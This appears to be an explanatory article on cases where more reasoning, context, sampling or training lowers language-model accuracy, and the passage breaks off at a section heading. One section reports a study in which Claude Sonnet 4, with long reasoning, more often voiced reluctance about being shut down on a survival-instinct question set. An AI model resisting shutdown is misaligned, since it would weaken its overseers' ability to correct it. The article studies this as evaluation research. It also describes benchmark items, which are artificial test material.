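# Behaviors that worsen with more reasoning, longer context, more sampling or more training

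## Four resources, and how to tell whether more of one makes a model worse

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. A token is about three quarters as long as an English word. The model's behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts during training and which stay fixed once people use the model. Anyone who builds or runs a model can increase four resources: reasoning before the answer, input, attempts at the same question, and training. Increasing any of these usually helps, but in some documented cases it makes a model less accurate, less consistent, or more prone to an unwanted behavior. Hard questions tend to produce both long answers and wrong ones, so longer reasoning can appear to cause errors when it doesn't.

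### The four resources

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The text of that reasoning is the reasoning trace, and its length in tokens is the first resource. To produce each token, the model processes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and adds one token to the text. A 200-token response therefore takes 200 separate passes through the weights, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026). The model generates reasoning tokens the same way as the visible answer, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, charges the same rate for both. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, says a request usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

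The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning the user asks for, but the user has only loose control over how much the model produces. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", and not every model accepts all of them. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the equivalent setting as "soft guidance", and the newest Claude models reject requests that specify a fixed number of reasoning tokens. Two experimental runs at the same setting can therefore differ a great deal in length.

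Context length is the number of tokens the model takes as input when it produces the next one. It includes the user's question, the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, any files, and whatever the model has written so far. Every model has a maximum, called the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory. For Claude Fable 5.1 the maximum is a million tokens, and the price per token is the same at any length. Context often grows without anyone choosing its length, as a conversation continues or as software adds the result of each search and test. A model that writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning also lengthens its context by 30,000 tokens, so harm from long reasoning may partly be harm from long context.

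The number of samples is how many separate answers the model generates to the same question. The model picks each token partly at random, so a second run usually gives a different text and sometimes a different answer. The developer or experimenter sets the number. Ten samples produce about ten times as much text as one, though they can run in parallel. The final answer then has to be chosen from the samples, for instance by majority vote or by a scoring program that keeps the answer it rates highest (best-of-n).

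A training step is one small adjustment to the model's weights, computed from a batch of example text or of the model's own scored answers. Only the developer sets the number of steps. The developer pays for them once, whereas the other three resources add to the cost of every request. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which make it possible to compare the model early and late in training.

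### What more of each normally buys

The broadest recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits on total tokens far above the usual ones. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied widely between models and was measured on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Scores on other benchmarks barely changed. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, gained 0.3 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. This is probably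 because extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chance of at least one right answer among N samples rises steadily with N, often in proportion to its logarithm. The accuracy of the answer finally picked levels off sooner, and it can fall when an imperfect judge picks the answer, a problem known as overoptimization. More training lowers a model's prediction error fairly smoothly. More context lets a model use facts missing from its weights, such as the documentation of a new software library, but Anthropic warns that "more context isn't automatically better".

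The scoring method can hide a decline in a model's answers. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit many answers within one run and scored each point in the run by the best answer so far, so the curve could not go down. In the runs without feedback, they also tried counting only the first or only the last submission. This lowered scores on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. The cumulative score is the right one for measuring what a model could do at its best, but the last-submission score is more useful to someone who receives only the final answer.

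### Shapes of curve, and meanings of "worse"

When a measure of behavior is plotted against the amount of a resource, the curve may rise, stay flat, fall, or rise to a peak and then fall. A falling curve is called inverse scaling, and one that rises and then falls is called an inverted U. An inverted U is easy to miss in a test at only two settings, because settings on opposite sides of the peak can show a rise, a fall or no change. The shape may be common. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports it across several studies of reasoning length and accuracy.

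Random variation can also make a curve rise or fall, so judging whether a model got worse requires a threshold. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) classify an accuracy curve as falling only if accuracy drops by more than 2% and the confidence intervals do not overlap. They classify smaller changes as flat, and larger changes with overlapping intervals as noisy.

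The measure on the vertical axis matters as much as the shape of the curve. It is usually accuracy, which does not capture consistency. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time over 100 questions. The first gets the same 60 questions right on every attempt, while the second gets each question right on six attempts out of ten. A user can learn which questions to trust the first model on, but not the second. The axis can also show how often a model does something unwanted, such as agreeing with a user's mistake or ignoring an instruction. These measures need not move together, and a model can become more accurate on a mathematics test while becoming more prone to flattery.

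The term "inverse scaling" comes from work on model size. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but no grand or second prizes because no task met the criteria for them. One winning task asked models to repeat a sentence that contained a mistake, and larger models more often corrected it. The organizers proposed four causes: memorized text that overrides the instructions, imitation of bad patterns in the training data, an easy task that resembles the real one, and misleading examples in the prompt. However, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported that performance recovered in still larger models on six of the eleven tasks, and that a single worked example in the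 prompt made the scaling curve U-shaped or flat on every task. Gema and colleagues found that the same tasks produced little decline when models reasoned for longer.

### Why long wrong answers prove little

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones. In a typical example from *MolecularIQ* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about molecules, the ten best models wrote much longer responses to questions they failed on every attempt than to questions they got right on every attempt. Questions that a model always fails are mostly hard, so this is close to a comparison between hard and easy questions, and it doesn't show that the models would do better with less reasoning. Xia and colleagues also explain such findings by difficulty, since models generate more tokens on harder problems, where the risk of failure is higher anyway.

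The natural conclusion can be very wrong. In an invented example, a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and the model spends 1,000 tokens on each easy question and 10,000 on each hard one.

| Questions | Tokens used | Right | Right if reasoning stops at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 1,000 | 95 | 95 |
| 100 hard | 10,000 | 60 | 40 |
| All 200 | | 155 | 135 |

Short answers are right 95% of the time and long ones 60%, a gap of 35 points. The 45 wrong answers average 9,000 tokens, twice the roughly 4,500 of the 155 right ones. Both differences come from the difficulty of the questions, which the answers alone don't show. Harder questions lead to longer answers and lower accuracy, and statisticians call such a hidden common cause a confounder. On the hard questions, the extra 9,000 tokens of reasoning raise accuracy by 20 points, so cutting the reasoning to 1,000 tokens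 would lose 20 right answers.

The example does not show that long reasoning is harmless. If the last column were 70 instead of 40 for the hard questions, the extra reasoning would be doing damage, but the columns for tokens and right answers would be the same, so we need the last column to distinguish the two cases.

### Controlled and natural variation

Filling in that last column requires controlled variation, in which the experimenter sets the amount of the resource. In natural variation, the experimenter only observes how the amount differs between runs. Gema and colleagues use both to study reasoning. In their controlled setup, they ask a model for a stated amount of reasoning, such as 0, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and compare accuracy at each level. In their natural setup, they don't specify a length. They draw five answers to each question, rank them from shortest to longest, and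 compute accuracy at each rank.

Ranking answers to the same question improves on the raw comparison because every rank then contains every question once, so difficulty can no longer produce the gap by itself. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) similarly compared each trace with the average for its question, using 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models. In most of the models, shorter traces were still more often right. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that this depends on the question. Length made little difference on questions a model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a right answer, and lower for shorter and longer answers.

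Even within one question, however, something other than length can cause the errors. *Re²* (2026) drew 128 answers per problem and again found the longer ones less accurate. It also examined the answers and found that the long ones typically went wrong early, by following a bad approach or overanalyzing the problem's assumptions, and rarely recovered. In that case the early mistake explains both the length and the error, and stopping the model sooner would not have corrected the answer.

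Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to remove this second confounder too. They paired a short and a long trace from the same model on the same question, and kept only pairs that another language model judged to follow the same plan. In the raw data for one model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252. But in the matched pairs, across 13 reasoning models on a mathematics benchmark, the longer trace was right only half a percentage point less often. This is good evidence that extra words alone do little harm. It is weaker evidence about reasoning as a whole, because the pairing excludes cases in which a model reasons for longer and switches from a good plan to a bad one.

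Controlled variation avoids these problems because the experimenter picks the level before the model sees the question. The same questions appear at every level, and a bad start cannot influence the setting. If accuracy falls as the requested budget rises, the request caused the fall, but the extra tokens may not have. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the budget they requested and the tokens the models used. Asking a model to think harder also changes the prompt, which could have its own effects. In Anthropic's coding tool, the effort setting changes how many files the model reads and how much it verifies, as well as how long it reasons, so comparing effort levels measures the combined effect of all three.

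Natural variation is still useful because it shows how a model behaves at the lengths it reaches unprompted, which an artificial budget may never reproduce. It can also support predictions where it cannot support causal claims. If longer answers to a question are more often wrong, for whatever reason, a program that chooses among several answers can do better by preferring short ones. Feng and colleagues found such gains, but the gains were larger when they chose the traces with the smallest share of abandoned steps. Neither result shows that a lower budget would improve any single answer.

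The same distinction applies to the other resources. An experimenter can lengthen a context by adding irrelevant text around a fixed question, whereas a naturally long conversation may be long because the first answers were poor. The number of samples is nearly always someone's choice, but some systems draw more for harder questions, which brings back the difficulty confound. For training, experimenters can test successive checkpoints on the same questions. McKenzie and colleagues had such results for an Anthropic model of fixed size, from 33.6 million to 400 billion training tokens. Checkpoints from a single run share that run's data and chance events, so a decline between two of them could be peculiar to the run. A second run with a different random starting point can test this.

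## Simple questions with distracting details, given more reasoning

In 2025, Gema and colleagues set out to find questions on which longer reasoning makes a model less accurate. Many of the questions they wrote need no reasoning, because the first few words contain the answer and most of the rest is irrelevant. They tested nine reasoning models from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and three models with publicly available weights, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Some models became less accurate with more reasoning, but the result depends heavily on whether the researchers requested the extra reasoning or only observed it.

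### How the study lengthened the reasoning

In the controlled setup, the researchers stated a budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the prompt, added a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told the model in capital letters to use all of its thinking tokens. They switched reasoning off for a budget of zero. OpenAI's models didn't have this switch, so the researchers tested them only at the low, medium and high effort settings. Each model answered every question three times at each budget.

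In the natural setup, the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis and didn't mention length, and the researchers compared the shorter and longer of five answers to each question. A third setup, called "cautioned", stated a budget but told the model that it didn't need to use all of it. This is a useful check, because telling the model to use 16,000 tokens on a trivial question could cause errors by itself.

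### Counting two objects

The counting questions name two objects, add between one and five irrelevant details, and ask how many objects there are. One example from Gema and colleagues begins "You have an apple and an orange", then mentions a friend's riddle that gives a 61% chance that the two are a Red Delicious and a navel, and ends "Calculate how many fruits you have." The answer to all 5,000 questions is 2. Half of the questions have numerical details like the 61% chance, and the other half have snippets of Python code.

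Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 got nearly 100% of the numerical questions right. With long reasoning it got 85–90%, in both the controlled and the natural setup. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped much more, but only in the natural setup. On questions with five numerical details, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. OpenAI's o3 stayed mostly stable, but it also wrote shorter traces than the other two, so we don't know whether it would have stayed accurate at the lengths where Opus 4 made mistakes.

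The code snippets reduced Opus 4's accuracy further, to about 80% in the controlled setup. In that setup, o3's accuracy rose with its effort setting but stayed below Opus 4's, even after Opus 4's had declined.

The reasoning traces suggest how the errors arise. One question tells the model that it has a board game and a video game, and asks it to calculate how many games it has. The irrelevant details include a 13% chance that the games are imported and a friend's opinion that the number is probably even and no more than 38. Without reasoning, Opus 4 answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered 2 several times but kept returning to the percentages. It answered 26, because 13 times 2 is an even number below 38. It also treated the word "calculate" as a sign that the question required arithmetic.

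Gema and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to try to use every detail in the prompt. Their finding that the type of detail matters supports this. When they inserted remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the opinions of other AI models, accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points. Such remarks are harder to use in a calculation than a list of probabilities.

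Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, measured attention in a small Qwen model as it answered the numerical questions. Attention is how strongly each earlier token influences the model's computation of the next one. The irrelevant details received much more attention when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the explanation, but the extra attention might have been a result of the model's mistakes in reasoning rather than their cause.

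Using every detail in a question can also be reasonable. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Apple, reported that adding one irrelevant statement to school mathematics problems cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with new statements, on GPT-4o and two newer Claude models, and found a similar drop. It then used GPT-5.5 to remove every question whose added statement a sensible reader might think relevant, which left 117 of 945 questions. On those, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

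Some of the counting questions have the same ambiguity. If a friend says you probably have no more than 38 games, you might well own more than the two just mentioned. This could explain why a model is less certain of the answer 2, but it doesn't justify answering 26. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* also didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so it can't explain why Opus 4 did better on these questions without reasoning.

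### Trivial questions that look like famous puzzles

Gema and colleagues suspected that a familiar presentation can also mislead a model. They wrote 812 questions that resemble well-known paradoxes but have trivial answers. One describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two of them share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. The real birthday paradox is about how few people it takes to make a shared birthday likely, and its solution will have appeared many times in a model's training data.

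Opus 4 and R1 both became less accurate on these questions as the requested reasoning budget rose. In their traces, the models often began by naming the paradox the question resembled, then applied its solution. In the controlled setup, adding irrelevant details tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, whereas the opposite happened to the Claude models on the ordinary counting questions. The researchers suggest that the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to recognize, so the model was more likely to answer the question actually asked.

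This is decent evidence that familiar framing causes errors, because accuracy changed when the researchers changed how recognizable the puzzle was. It is weaker evidence about why *longer* reasoning does harm, since a model could recall the wrong solution in its first sentence and give the same wrong answer after 200 tokens or 10,000. For o3, the explanation is also inferred only from the pattern of scores, because the researchers could not inspect its reasoning.

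### Predicting students' grades

The grade-prediction task uses survey data about real students. The model receives a student's gender, stress level and daily hours of study, sleep, socializing, exercise and other activities, and predicts a grade between 0 and 10. Study time is by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades.

When the prompt contained no examples, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini made larger errors as the requested reasoning budget rose. R1 did too, though less consistently. Qwen3-32B improved, and the remaining models showed no clear trend. For one student whose grade was 7.3, Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and 5 with a budget of 16,384. The student studied for 6.2 hours a day, but in the long trace Opus 4 focused on too little sleep and on nine hours of daily exercise, which it interpreted as a sign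 of exhaustion.

The nine hours of physical activity are probably an artifact of the survey. In the sample records, each student's hours add up to exactly 24, so "physical activity" seems to be the time left over after the other answers. Opus 4 noticed the total and considered a data error, but took the figure at face value. Its quick guess was better because it didn't rely on this uninformative figure.

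The same shift appears across the whole dataset: as the reasoning budget rose, Opus 4's predictions followed study hours less closely and depended more on sleep and stress. The researchers describe this as a move from a sensible prior belief, that study matters most, to a plausible but wrong one. This explanation has better evidence than the other two because it is based on measuring the model's predictions at each requested budget instead of interpreting what the model wrote.

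Examples in the prompt largely solved the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, Opus 4's predictions continued to track study hours at every reasoning budget. The decline disappeared in all the models except o3-mini. Examples can also mislead. In another test, the researchers altered the data so that students fell into subgroups, then gave the models examples from one subgroup and asked about another. The typical error was 1.2 to 1.5 grade points, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from the same subgroup. Extra reasoning made no difference in either case.

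### Logic-grid puzzles

The fourth task does require reasoning. Each of its 200 puzzles describes a row of five to eight people who differ in their hobbies, sports, drinks and so on. The model uses dozens of clues to work out, for example, where the supporter of a certain football team stands. Gema and colleagues estimate that an efficient solver would need about 6,400 tokens for the largest puzzle, well within the limit.

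Requesting more reasoning produced mixed results. Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini improved. Opus 4 improved, then got worse, then recovered. OpenAI's o3 improved only on the largest puzzles, which were also the only ones without distracting clues. The study's main text reports a pronounced decline for R1, but its appendix describes the trend as flat to noisy.

In the natural setup, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. In the shortest traces, the models typically worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and often questioned deductions that were already correct.

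### Statements about being shut down

The study also includes 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about attitudes that could matter for safety, such as whether a model seeks power or accepts correction. One set, called Survival Instinct, has 953 questions about being turned off. A typical question asks whether the model is okay with being unplugged now that its developers have built a better assistant. The score is the share of answers that express no wish to keep running.

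Claude Sonnet 4's share of these safe answers fell from 60% without reasoning to 47% with long reasoning, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and R1's stayed at about 71–72%. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about the matter. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it described a "subtle reluctance about potential termination" in one answer, and it often added that it couldn't tell whether such a preference was real or simulated.

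The researchers highlighted this set because its trend was clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. With 15 sets and nine models there are 135 combinations, and some would show a trend by chance. But the standard error of a percentage based on 953 questions is only about 1.6 points, so a 13-point fall is too large to be a chance result picked from 135. The flat or noisy results in the other sets do show that the effect is specific to one model and one set of questions, and that reasoning doesn't generally make models express a wish to survive.

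The fall is harder to interpret. The model is choosing between two statements about itself, and no action follows. The short answers may also be less informative than the long ones, since a flat denial could just be a phrase the model learned in training. The result is good evidence that a safety test can give different scores with and without reasoning, but poor evidence that Sonnet 4 would resist being shut down.

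### Tasks on which more reasoning did no harm

Longer reasoning had little effect on the accuracy of the three models tested, Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, on each of four standard sets of school arithmetic problems. One set, GSM-IC, contains irrelevant sentences, though simpler ones than the riddles in the counting task. The models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens per problem, less than on the counting questions, so these results provide little evidence about how very long reasoning would affect accuracy.

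On nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, accuracy mostly rose or stayed flat with more reasoning. The main exception was a task in which the model must end a famous phrase in an unusual way. Sonnet 4 did worse on it with reasoning turned on, but longer reasoning didn't lower its accuracy further. So long reasoning seems to do harm only under specific conditions, which differ from those that make larger models do worse. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) likewise found that assigned reasoning length had almost no effect on questions with a definite answer.

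### Could confusion explain both the length and the errors?

One objection to the study is that confusion may cause a model both to reason for longer and to answer wrongly. Suppose a model answers the same counting question five times. In four runs it correctly answers 2 after little reasoning. In the fifth it is distracted by the percentages, writes 5,000 tokens and answers 26. The longest answer is wrong, but its length didn't cause the error. Ranking answers to the same question by length doesn't rule out this explanation, because the confusion can arise in one run and not the others.

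The objection applies fully to the natural setup but much less to the controlled one, where each point on the curve is the average of all answers at a given requested budget, including the confused runs, whatever their length. The table lists the models that clearly got worse in each setup.

| Task | Worse when asked for more reasoning | Worse in their own longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical details | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | the same three, o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B, R1 |
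| Counting, code snippets | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 |
| Grades, no examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini, R1 | Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini |
| Logic puzzles | none clearly (accounts of R1 differ) | all nine |

The objection holds for the most dramatic result in the study, R1's fall from 70% to 30%. When the researchers asked R1 for more reasoning on the same questions, its accuracy showed no clear decline. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B did better on the numerical questions when asked to reason more, but worse when their own answers ran longer. The objection also holds for the decline on the logic puzzles, which appears consistently only in the natural setup.

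The Claude models' decline on the counting questions and the declines of Opus 4 and R1 on the imitation paradoxes still hold. The larger errors in grade prediction still hold for the models in the middle column. Sonnet 4's change on the shutdown questions, which the researchers tested only with requested budgets, also holds.

The request for more reasoning, rather than the reasoning itself, may have lowered accuracy. The order to use every token can't be the whole cause, because the Claude models still got worse on the numerical questions in the cautioned setup, where using the full budget was optional. It may be part of the cause, since Opus 4 lost less accuracy on the code questions in that setup. But even an optional budget of 16,384 tokens could lead the model to treat a question as harder than it looks. Researchers can test whether the request matters by cutting a finished reasoning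 trace short and asking for the answer, which changes the amount of reasoning but not the request.

The objection also applies to the proposed mechanisms. A particular run may well go wrong because the model tries to use every detail or recalls a memorized solution, but either could happen early and produce a long trace as a by-product. The loss of a sensible prior belief is harder to explain this way, because Opus 4's predictions shifted as the researchers raised the reasoning budget.

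In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues added irrelevant material to 11 existing benchmarks and found that longer answers were then less accurate. They observed the length of the answers but didn't set it. The more closely the irrelevant material resembled the question, the more tokens the models used and the more mistakes they made. The researchers take this as a sign that scaling up reasoning does harm when distractions are present, but we would expect the same results if the distractions caused the length and the errors separately.

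*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) shows the same gap between observed and requested reasoning. It tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on decisions in long projects, where how good a decision is depends on later work. Both models reasoned longest on the questions they most often got wrong, yet moving from the lowest to the highest effort setting changed their accuracy by only −0.2 and +2.2 points.

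### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the full set of tasks on the leading models of 2026. *Lost in the Noise* is the closest equivalent, but the models it tested also date from 2025. Several studies have varied the reasoning effort of newer models on other tasks and mostly found that more effort helped or made no difference.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 logic questions of increasing size, each in two equivalent wordings. At medium and high effort, the model was nearly perfect on all but the largest questions. At low effort, it was much less consistent between the two wordings. On the largest questions, even at high effort, accuracy was 94% on the original wording but only 65% on the equivalent one. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which tests close inspection of images, raising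 GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its "xhigh" setting increased accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. Spending 31 times as much per question didn't improve Claude Fable 5's accuracy, but it didn't clearly lower it either. The test has only 85 questions, so it could have missed a small decline.

Unlike these two studies, *DecoyCount* (2026) used irrelevant details designed to mislead. Models had to count something in images that contained decoys. When the decoys were duplicates, GPT-6 Astra was right 26% of the time. Its accuracy was 25% with a general instruction to make more effort and 72% with a hint suited to that type of decoy. Across all seven types of decoy, the general instruction changed accuracy by between −2 and +12 points. Decoys clearly still mislead a leading model, but telling it to try harder did little damage. This is only indirect evidence about longer reasoning, because an instruction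 in the prompt is not the same as a larger reasoning budget.

The effect of reasoning on distraction may also depend on the model's ability. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) hid distracting instructions in reference text and compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning hurt models with up to about 32 billion weights and helped larger ones. The larger models also have a different internal design, so size may not be the reason. *DAGGER* (2026) found that irrelevant details in mathematics problems lowered scores by 14 to 20 points for reasoning models and by up to 41 points for ordinary models prompted to work step by step. Because these are different models, the comparison can't show how more reasoning would affect any one of them.

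The counting questions are public, so testing current models on them would be easy. But a model that saw the questions in training could answer 2 from memory, however long it reasoned. Gema and colleagues included a unique string of characters in the dataset so that developers can find and exclude it from their training data, but new questions of the same kind would be a safer test.

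## Reasoning that reaches the right answer and then leaves it

On one of the counting questions with distracting details, Claude Opus 4 considered the right answer, 2, several times before it answered 26. To find out how common this is, researchers cut a finished reasoning trace at successive points and make the model answer from the reasoning up to each cut, so that only the amount of reasoning changes. These tests show that a model could often have answered correctly long before it stopped reasoning, and that models reach some right answers and then change them, though the largest study overestimates how much this lowers accuracy.

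### Cutting a trace and asking for an answer

The model first writes a complete reasoning trace and answers. The researchers divide the trace into steps, normally at line breaks. They then give the model the question and the first step of its own reasoning, add text that closes the reasoning, and record the answer. They repeat this with the first two steps, the first three, and so on up to the whole trace, and once with no reasoning. If the answers after 0 to 5 steps are wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong and wrong, the model could have answered correctly after two steps but switched to a wrong answer after the fourth.

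The closing text differs between studies. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) add a sentence saying that the answer has suddenly become clear, then open an answer box, so the model must answer at once. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) insert the marker that normally ends a model's reasoning, then allow an answer of up to 4,096 tokens. Their instructions ask for step-by-step work, so a model cut off early can continue working in its answer, which probably raises the scores at early cuts.

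When a model is forced to answer partway through its reasoning, a right answer shows that it can produce that answer from that point, but not that it had already settled on it. *DyCon* (2026) avoids forced answers by having another language model read the trace and find where the right answer first appears. The median position was about 33% of the way through the trace for QwQ-32B and 43% for a small Qwen3 model.

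### How often models lose a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues find the first point at which the model answers correctly if its reasoning is cut off there, and count all reasoning after that point as overthinking. They call the overthinking verbose if the final answer is also right, because the extra text only wastes tokens, and harmful if the final answer is wrong. The harmful rate is the share of all questions that the model gets right at some cut but wrong at the end. It equals the accuracy the model would have if it always stopped at its first right answer, minus its actual accuracy.

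They tested five models that reason about images, on six sets of questions. The table gives the harmful rate on three of the sets.

| Model | Diagrams (AI2D) | Mathematics with images (MathVista) | Mixed image questions (MMStar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| MM-Eureka | 5.0% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.1% | 11.9% | 13.7% |
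| R1-VL | 7.8% | 14.2% | 12.3% |

Outside the text-only tests, the highest rate was 23.3%, for R1-VL on a harder set of mathematics problems. Two models were tested on text alone. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate was 22.1% for Qwen3 and 20.3% for InternS1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it was 33.3% for both. The AIME rates may be based on only 12 questions for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1. The competition has 30 problems, but every percentage reported for Qwen3 is a multiple of 1/12, and every one for InternS1 is a multiple of 1/18.

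These rates probably overstate how often a model finds the answer and then loses it. The researchers drew only one answer at each cut, so a lucky guess at any cut counts as reaching the answer. A model that guessed independently at random at each of ten cuts on a four-option question would be right at least once 94% of the time. Real answers at neighboring cuts vary much less because they are based on mostly the same text, but a long trace still gives the model many chances to guess right.

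Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions. But among questions that a model got right at some cut, they found a harmful share of 0.11 for multiple choice and 0.24 for free-form answers. This is good evidence that guessing can't explain all the harmful cases, since a model rarely guesses a free-form answer correctly. It doesn't show that the format causes the difference, because the questions also differ between formats.

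The researchers also had a language model compare the last cut that gave the right answer with the final trace in 4,842 harmful cases. In one example, a model correctly counted six bricks, then claimed that two were missing on the right side and answered five. Most cases involved a misread image, as in this example, or a logical error. Calculation errors were not the most common type for any model on any question set. However, the "logical" category includes unjustified changes of answer, so in some cases the label only restates that the answer changed.

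### Accuracy along the trace

Guan and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Each model wrote 16 reasoning traces per question. The researchers cut each trace about every 256 tokens and drew 16 answers at each cut to reduce the role of luck. For each trace, they took the earliest cut with the highest share of right answers as its peak. They then calculated the share of reasoning tokens that came after the peak and the drop in accuracy from the peak to the end.

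On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the peak, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points below it. The results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Reasoning tokens after the peak | Drop from peak to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
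| Science (GPQA) | 63.2% | 61.4% | 16.98 points |

The drop also varied by model. It was 5.6 points for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights and 13.4 points for a model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's traces. Even two traces by the same model on the same question typically differed by 10 points.

The MATH-500 result shows that a model can reason for far too long and lose almost no accuracy. The figures also don't support skipping reasoning, since the six models averaged 36% accuracy without it and 72% with complete traces.

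### Why a peak chosen afterwards overstates the loss

The measured peak is the highest of many noisy readings. Suppose a model's true chance of answering correctly is 50% at every cut of a trace, so the extra reasoning neither helps nor hurts. With 16 answers at each cut, a reading will often be 7 or 9 correct, and occasionally 12 or 13. The average trace in the study had 8,281 tokens, or about 32 cuts. The highest of 32 such readings averages about 75%, while the final reading averages 50% because it isn't selected for being high. The method would therefore report a loss of about 25 percentage points even though accuracy had not declined.

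This is close to the worst case. Readings are noisiest when the true chance is 50%, and have no noise when the model always gives the same answer, as it often does near the end of a trace. The bias therefore differs between tasks. On MATH-500, where models are nearly always right, a reading can't exceed the true chance by much. On GPQA it can exceed it by much more, so part of the gap between 1.83 and 16.98 points probably comes from the measurement.

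Guan and colleagues show the bias in an appendix but don't correct for it. They repeated the calculation with random subsets of the 16 answers at each cut. The average drop was 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16. A real loss would not depend on how many answers the researchers drew. The four values lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against one over the square root of the number of answers, which is how sampling noise shrinks. Extending that line to unlimited answers gives a rough estimate of about 7 points, which suggests that about a fifth of the reported loss is noise. The study's confidence interval of 8.36 to 9.72 points doesn't account for this bias, because the researchers treated the readings at each cut as exact.

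The researchers could remove this part of the bias with their existing data by using eight answers per cut to find the peak and the other eight to measure accuracy there.

Even with perfect readings, the measure would still overstate the loss from further reasoning, because it counts traces that get worse without offsetting them with traces that get better. For example, two traces on the same question might each have a 50% chance of a right answer at the halfway point. One then reaches the right answer and ends at 100%, while the other goes wrong and ends at 0%. Average accuracy is 50% at both points, so stopping halfway would gain nothing. But the measure records a loss of zero for the first trace and 50 points for the second, for an average loss of 25 points.

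The researchers also calculated how accurate the models would be with the best possible token limit for each question, applied to all 16 traces for that question. This gave about 76%, compared with 72.3% for complete traces. The result is less affected by lucky stopping points, because a shared limit can't stop each trace at its own best point. But the researchers still chose the limits knowing the right answers, so stopping models from reasoning too long on certain questions would gain at most about 4 points on average.

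Some evidence of harm also doesn't depend on a peak. Most steps late in the traces left accuracy unchanged, but those that changed it began to lower it more often than they raised it. Late reasoning does seem to harm accuracy in some traces, but much less than the headline figure implies.

### Three explanations

#### Errors that accumulate

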